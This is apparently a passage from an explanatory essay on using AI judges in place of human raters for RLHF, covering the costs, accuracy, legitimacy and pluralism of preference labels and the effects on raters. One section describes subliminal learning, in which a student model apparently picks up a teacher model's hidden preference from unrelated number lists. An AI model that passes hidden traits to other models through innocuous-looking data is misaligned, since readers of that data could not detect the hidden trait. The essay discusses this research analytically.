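In the Skywork process, people carefully label some pairs, and Liu and colleagues test their current reward model on them. For each pair the model gets wrong, they search a large pool for eight similar pairs. For each pair it gets right, they look for 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. A correct prediction at 90% confidence leads to one more pair, and one at 60% leads to four. AI judges label the new pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The researchers then train a new reward model and repeat the process.

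They also compared how often four labeling methods reproduced the project's own human labels, both for questions with a fairly objective answer and for more subjective ones (see table).

| Method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

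Human guidance clearly helped the AI judges match these labels. The figures are weaker evidence that AI judges with human guidance are more accurate than people. The people who made the reference labels used AI assistants, search engines and AI-written guidelines for each pair, so raters without AI tools had to reproduce decisions made with them. The examples in the last row also came from the same set of human labels as the reference. If an example shared a prompt with the pair under test, the judge could partly copy the human decision.

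The pairs were probably also clearer than average, because people started with objective and uncontroversial ones and discarded any they couldn't decide. This is nearly the opposite of sending people the most disputed pairs. It makes sense if people's role is to teach the judge what a good label looks like, but it provides little guidance on the pairs they discarded.

After eight rounds, the researchers used their reward models to filter tens of millions more pairs without human help. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

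#### Is a small share of human labels enough?

People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, or less than 2%. The true number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 people together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported 10 to 70 cents per pair, these would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000, but part of the work was unpaid because some researchers labeled pairs themselves.

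The percentage is small mainly because the AI-labeled pool is enormous. A team with 50,000 pairs that copied the 0.4% share would have only 200 human labels, far too few to find a judge's weaknesses in many subjects. The absolute number of human labels matters more, and 100,000 would cost about $310,000 at the price given earlier for one crowd vote per pair. Skywork's results support using AI to get more out of a large human dataset, but they don't show that a few hundred labels are enough.

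### Giving raters AI help

AI can also help people before they choose. In the Skywork project, raters could ask AI assistants to explain a specialist subject or run code. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they were not allowed to leave the whole decision to a model.

To test this, Liu and colleagues had the same raters label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. They then measured how much each set improved a reward model with an average score of 71.0.

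| What raters had | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| An AI-written description of what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The description, search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabeled them, so only the last improvement is clearly larger than that difference. In a separate test, selecting pairs with AI judges alone added 0.1 points. Plain human labels may therefore have been barely better than AI ones, and most of the benefit came from giving people a way to check answers.

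The test doesn't separate the effect of the search engine from that of the AI assistant, so it's unclear which helped more. This matters because a rater may simply adopt the assistant's opinion. As a safeguard, raters could record a choice before they see that opinion. If most later changes follow the assistant even when it is wrong, the assistant has made the labels less independent.

Liu and colleagues also found that models with suitable tools were faster and more reliable than the project's human raters for mathematics and code. Some pairs required specialist knowledge to judge, and the alternative to using AI for those was hiring an expensive expert.

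### Having experts write the rules

Developers can also have experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies. Lambert gives instructions for generating rubrics with weighted criteria for science questions. For a question about energy in a closed system, an answer might earn 5 points for stating that total mechanical energy stays the same, 3 for calculating each stage and 1 for a helpful example. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 6 points out of 9. The model being trained writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

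A rubric can remain useful for longer than a comparison because it describes what any answer to the prompt should contain. When the model changes, the judge can use the same rubric to score its new answers. A rubric that takes an expert an hour to write costs $166.50 at the earlier pay and vendor margin, and it can be used to score thousands of answers. The same money buys three 20-minute expert votes on a single pair.

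In many projects, however, a language model writes the rubrics too. Lambert reports that training with rubrics has meaningfully improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Tests of judges also provide some evidence that rubrics help. Liu and colleagues report that two models that check answers against rubrics scored 80.5% and 82.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4 as a judge. Skywork's new model scored 84.1% without rubrics, so rubrics aren't the only way to improve a judge.

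A rubric's usefulness depends on its criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure ancient artifacts. The rubric's five strict rules require five artifacts from different cultures, with descriptions and an air of mystery. Accuracy appears only as part of a less important criterion about clear communication, so an answer could list five invented artifacts and still meet every strict rule.

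An expert would probably add a rule that the artifacts must exist, but the judge would then have to know or look up whether they do. Experts help most when they put the necessary facts into the rubric, such as the correct dose of a medicine. This is harder for open-ended requests, where nobody can list every acceptable answer.

### What developers still have to pay people for

A developer needs a trusted sample of human labels to check its AI judge. The developer should choose the pairs at random, because a sample of split votes would miss errors the judge makes consistently. People should label at least some of the pairs without AI help, so that the judge and its test don't share mistakes.

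With 500 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. An average over all subjects could hide a serious weakness in one of them, so a developer testing ten subjects would want 500 pairs for each. Collecting one vote on each of the 5,000 pairs would cost about $16,000 with crowd workers and $345,000 with experts.

A second person should also label each pair, to show how much agreement is realistic. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% agreement on summaries with an earlier estimate of 73% to 77% between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was confident. Two people would probably agree more often on those pairs too, so the judge may look as good as a person only because its pairs were easier.

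Developers also need people for subjects in which the AI judge has no more knowledge than the model it is helping to train. Such a judge can still help. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model scored its own answers during training, and raters preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time. This may be because it is easier to judge whether an answer is clear and helpful than to write one.

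AI judges can fail when they lack the relevant knowledge, as GPT-4o's near-random choices on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs show. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. A developer can decide whether to use AI labels in each subject by comparing the judge with experts on pairs where one answer contains a known error. If the judge does little better than chance, more AI labels won't help, and the developer will have to buy expert comparisons or have experts write the missing facts into rubrics.

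## Which values does the shift to AI feedback put at risk?

An AI judge that passes every accuracy test can still be a poor substitute for human raters, depending on why the developer consulted people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, which gives the developer a reason to follow their choice because of who they are, even when the developer disagrees.

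The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column shows what his distinction implies for a developer who switches to an AI judge.

| Role of the raters | Example | What the developer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Little, if the judge follows the designers faithfully |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Accuracy, if the judge knows less than the raters |
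| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Accuracy, if the judge misreads the community |
| Authority | Should the assistant take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Legitimacy |

OpenAI wanted the contractors who rated InstructGPT's outputs to apply its researchers' preferences. An AI judge that matched those preferences more often than the contractors did would serve that purpose better.

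If raters provide evidence, the developer should use either raters or an AI judge, whichever is more accurate. An AI judge has some evidence even about what people find offensive, since its training data includes many examples of people using the word "offensive". But those examples may be years old, and they come from people who write a lot of text.

AI feedback doesn't gain authority by being accurate, just as a pollster who could predict every ballot still couldn't appoint the winner. Coyne thinks a group of raters can have authority only if it is random or representative, like a small legislature, and if the developer agrees to be bound by it. Hardly any rater pool has met both conditions. The early pools at OpenAI and Anthropic were small, and OpenAI chose its raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Replacing pools like these with AI feedback loses no legitimacy, because they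 had none. But the developer does give up the chance to build a better pool, which would be expensive.

### Whose views do the labels contain?

PRISM comes closer to a representative pool. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 crowd workers, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses. They asked about controversial and value-laden subjects and gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so other researchers can check who preferred what. But all the participants spoke English, which excludes most people in many of the countries the dataset might be used to represent.

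Better representation matters only if different raters would produce a different model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man with 18% lower odds would have a 45% chance.

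Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven small language models on feedback from one group at a time. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings, or on White rather than Black participants' ratings, raised the models' scores for emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points. Training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but it doesn't show that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. If its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those of liberal or White raters, models trained on those raters' feedback will score higher for that reason alone. People in the same group also disagreed a lot, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so a developer can't capture the range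 of views just by hiring equal numbers from each group.

The developer's method of combining the ratings made a larger difference than who gave them. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| What the developer trains on | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 points |
| The average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
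| The majority rating | 15.8 points |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The first conclusion is better supported. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the last method, which drops those answers, leaves roughly 260 of 1,761, and its poor result could reflect a lack of data. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, although an average also hides who disagreed. The benefit may come from recording how toxic an answer seemed overall. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model serves minorities better.

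Ali and colleagues cite a study in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. A developer who replaces a varied group of people with several AI judges would therefore probably get a narrower range of opinions.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and choices for answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar quality overall. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the average of 25 widely spread ratings is less certain and so harder for any judge to predict.

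#### Do human labels preserve minority views?

Developers can also lose minority views when they use human labels. Chua and colleagues let Malaysians accept several answers to each prompt. A majority accepted the third answer on 73 of 107 prompts, but it was the single winner on only 14. The count of winners exaggerates the loss, because no answer had a clear lead on 44 prompts. If the researchers always gave ties to the answer listed first, the third answer could never win a tie. Still, any method that keeps only the winner will discard many answers that most people accept.

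A majority label can also hide regional differences. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If a developer hired three raters from the Malay majority to judge an answer about these privileges, their label would probably miss the East Malaysian view, and an AI judge's label might miss it too.

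People's value judgments can also be inconsistent, so not every minority vote expresses a considered view. But a developer can repeat the question or ask for a reason. Chua and colleagues collected written reasons, some of which supported the discarded answers. For example, participants accepted an answer about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career obligations.

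#### What about goods that nobody lists?

Raters may also value qualities that don't fit neatly under helpfulness or harmlessness. In Ali and colleagues' data, people also rated 20.8% of the emotionally aware answers as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. If a rater preferred one of these answers, the label wouldn't record whether they liked the emotional awareness or overlooked the bias.

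An AI judge can score many qualities separately at little extra cost, as GPT-4 did with four qualities for UltraFeedback. But the developer has to think of each quality in advance. A human rater who enjoys an unusual joke can choose it even if the instructions don't mention originality, while an AI judge with a fixed list may give the joke no credit for being original.

### Are models becoming more alike?

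If AI judges reward the same familiar answers, models trained on their labels could become less original and more alike. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found many similar answers. For 25 of these models, they generated 50 answers per request and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced the same self-help motto word for word, though both were Qwen models from the same company.

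Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format, even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated prompts aren't a matched baseline.

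The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers are therefore better described as one dominant metaphor and many rare ones than as two groups, but this does little to suggest that the models are more original. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects tested.

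Neither team collected answers from people. If 70% of people also compared time to a river, the models would look only slightly less original than people. The teams also didn't compare models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels, so their results can't show that AI feedback caused the similarity. It could also come from shared training text, training on other models' answers, or human raters who prefer familiar phrases.

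A researcher could separate these causes by training copies of one model on human and AI labels for the same pairs, then asking each copy and a group of people for 50 answers to the same prompts. Changing the prompt is a partial remedy for developers and users. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made answers more varied, so less common ideas are still available to someone who asks for them.

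### Can a reward model keep disagreement?

RLHF can remove minority preferences even when the labels record them accurately. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model initially gives each answer half the time. A well-fitted reward model will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In theory, RLHF then changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

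The factor β is larger when training optimizes more strongly for the score. With β = 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, matching the public's preferences. With β = 5, it gives A 88% of the time, and with β = 10, 98%, so the 40% of people who prefer B will hardly ever see it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several reward models instead of one. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The developer trains a separate language model with each reward model, then shows users several answers, lets them pick a language model, or draws one at random for each request.

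The developer doesn't need a reward model for every person. Suppose we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, and a share p of the public prefers A. The expected squared difference between the group's split and the public's is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small group with this kind of accuracy always exists, although finding a perfect one can be computationally infeasible. They also prove that a developer can remove reward models that represent extreme views without losing much accuracy.

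In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to capture. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models usually matched the split in raters' votes better than any single model that always sides with one answer. That is easy to beat, because such a model is off by 40 percentage points when people split 60–40. An ordinary reward model already predicts that split if it scores the more popular answer 0.41 higher. Several reward models are more useful when training the language model, because training on one score would favor the more popular answer too strongly. Halpern and colleagues didn't train language models to test this, but they found that their reward models ranked new answers differently.

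A set of reward models can also match the votes without any of them matching a real person's views. Suppose people split evenly on two questions, one about religion and one about drug laws. Half could be conservative on both and half liberal on both, or half could be conservative only on religion and the other half only on drug laws. The vote totals would be the same either way, so Halpern and colleagues can't recover the actual groups without knowing who cast each vote. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, uses that information to predict how each rater would vote, and the developer decides which groups count and in what proportion.

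Both methods need several people's votes on the same kind of question. Four crowd votes on each of 10,000 pairs would cost about $124,000 at the earlier price of $3.10 per vote. Asking one AI judge four times is much cheaper, but variation in its answers reflects the judge's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. Developers who want models to preserve public disagreement will have to keep paying for some human votes.

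### Does the judge share the model's blind spots?

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who doesn't make the same mistakes. An AI judge may have been trained on much of the same text as the model it judges, and may even be a copy of that model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they start from. They had ten reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier test of two models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to "Freedom".

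Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual standards of psychology.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. For each word, they took the probability p that Gemma would answer with it and the probability q that Llama would, and calculated:

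score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

A word that Llama gives 60% of the time and Gemma gives 10% of the time scores 0.63. If the probabilities are 0.01% and 0.0001%, the score is only 0.0002, so words that neither model is likely to use hardly count. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 entries, and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. The models already preferred achievement or relationship words before developers trained them to follow instructions.

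Preference data can reduce the difference. When Christian and colleagues trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on identical data, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the difference between them. But a similar difference between these models and Qwen-based ones remained after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, a cheaper form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a few new ones. Training all the weights might have removed more of the difference.

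These results apply to human feedback too, since a reward model trained on human labels starts from a language model. At the earlier price, 100,000 crowd comparisons would cost about $940,000. AI labels would be far cheaper but might replace the reward model's inherited values with the judge's. If a developer uses the same family of models for the judge, the reward model and the assistant, nothing in the process is likely to correct a value they share.

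This last step is only an argument. Christian and colleagues mostly studied one-word answers such as "Love" and "Freedom", neither of which is a mistake. They didn't test whether AI judges based on Llama and Gemma choose different answers to ordinary requests. Having both judges label the same 1,000 pairs in both orders would test this for less than $100 at the prices assumed earlier.

#### Can values pass through unrelated text?

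A model may also pick up preferences from another model's writing, even when the text doesn't mention them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes showed the same preference, adding phrases such as "Purrfect!" to its answers. Researchers have reported the effect in several OpenAI models and in small models from Qwen and Google.

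If the effect were common, a developer couldn't ensure that AI-written training data was safe just by reading it. But the paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which would make it a result of how researchers trained the student model rather than a general property of model-written text. The paper focuses on models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

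The student in these experiments also learned from text the teacher wrote, while an AI judge often supplies only a choice between two answers. The concern is therefore stronger for methods such as Constitutional AI, where models also write the revised answers. The experiments don't show whether a judge's choices alone can pass on an unrelated preference.

Human raters share some blind spots too. Anthropic's crowd workers, for example, overlooked broken links. But these blind spots may differ from the ones an AI judge shares with the model.

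### Who chose the principles, and who can contest them?

Outsiders can read the published principles behind Constitutional AI and object to one of them, which is hardly possible with 100,000 rater choices recorded without reasons. The principles also show more of what the developer wants than instructions to human raters do. Coyne points out that those instructions are often as brief as "avoid harmfulness", so raters have to decide the rest themselves.

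A written constitution also makes it clearer who is responsible. If the judge only extends the developer's judgment, the developer can't blame anyone else for the result, whereas a developer that uses human raters can claim to have trusted independent people. Coyne warns that this claim may be misleading if the developer screened out raters who disagreed with it, because the developer then still made most of the decisions.

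But outsiders can't tell from the principles alone how a judge will apply them. A judge that gives more weight to freedom and one that gives more weight to close relationships could choose different answers as what Anthropic's "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, for example when a user asks whether to move abroad for work or stay near an aging parent. To contest the result, outsiders would also need to see some of the judge's decisions and to know whether the developer used the published principles at all. Anthropic's 2026 system cards leave that second point unclear.

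#### Can the public write the principles?

Coyne describes a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group writes the principles. The developer chooses a group that is representative, or that has some other feature that makes its decisions legitimate. The AI judge then extends this group's judgment instead of that of the developer's staff.

This is the best reply to the objection that AI feedback takes authority away from the public, since few human raters ever had that authority. It is also cheaper than representative labeling. An hour of discussion among 1,000 people paid $20 each would cost $20,000, plus recruitment and organization. Having 100 people vote on each of 50,000 pairs would cost about $15.5 million.

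People who agree on a principle may still disagree about cases. Almost everyone may want an assistant to be respectful, but some find a blunt answer to a religious question honest and others find it insulting. The AI judge decides such cases, and the group may never learn how. A developer could have the group label 200 pairs that the judge has already labeled, then revise the principles where the two sets of labels differ. The developer also has to commit in advance to accepting the group's decisions. Otherwise the group has only given advice, and calling the result a public constitution would be one of the misleading claims that Coyne warns about.

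Written principles can make human labels easier to contest too. In Inverse Constitutional AI, another method that Coyne mentions, a language model extracts principles from existing human labels. If one of these principles were "prefer the longer answer", the developer could correct the labels or change the instructions. The principle would still be a guess about why people chose as they did.

Raters can also hold a developer to account by speaking publicly about what they see, as Ed Stackhouse did when he warned Congress about Bard. If fewer people take part in training, fewer can report problems. It is hard to say how much this matters, because many raters sign confidentiality agreements or know little about how the developer uses their labels.

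### What happens to the raters?

AI feedback spares people from reading harmful text, but it also takes away paid work. Anthropic's AI judge made 182,831 comparisons in 2022. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, people would have spent about 15,200 hours on them and earned about $305,000. Losing this work may be a relief to people with other well-paid options, but those without such options lose income and may have to take a worse job.

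Developers can also protect human raters without replacing them with AI. Chua and colleagues warned participants about sensitive subjects, let them skip any prompt and promised to pay for completed work if they withdrew. These protections are easier to offer in a small study than in a project set up to label violent or hateful answers, because somebody has to read those answers.

We don't know how many raters have lost work to AI judges. Total spending on human data appears to have grown in 2026, so the industry as a whole hasn't stopped hiring. But much of the new work is for experts, so it probably goes to different people from those who lost work. A crowd worker who used to compare everyday answers can't take a job that requires a medical degree.

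Raters may also lose some influence over how models behave, although most had little. Anthropic's early crowd workers had more than most because they could interpret "helpful" for themselves. Nobody had formally given them this influence, and raters lose it when a written rule and an AI judge replace their interpretations.

The savings could pay for better conditions for the raters who remain, though developers don't have to spend them that way. A developer that replaces 50,000 crowd comparisons with AI labels saves about $468,000 at the prices estimated earlier. A tenth of that would cover roughly 1,560 extra hours of crowd work, including the vendor's margin, and raters could use those hours to check facts without a strict time limit.
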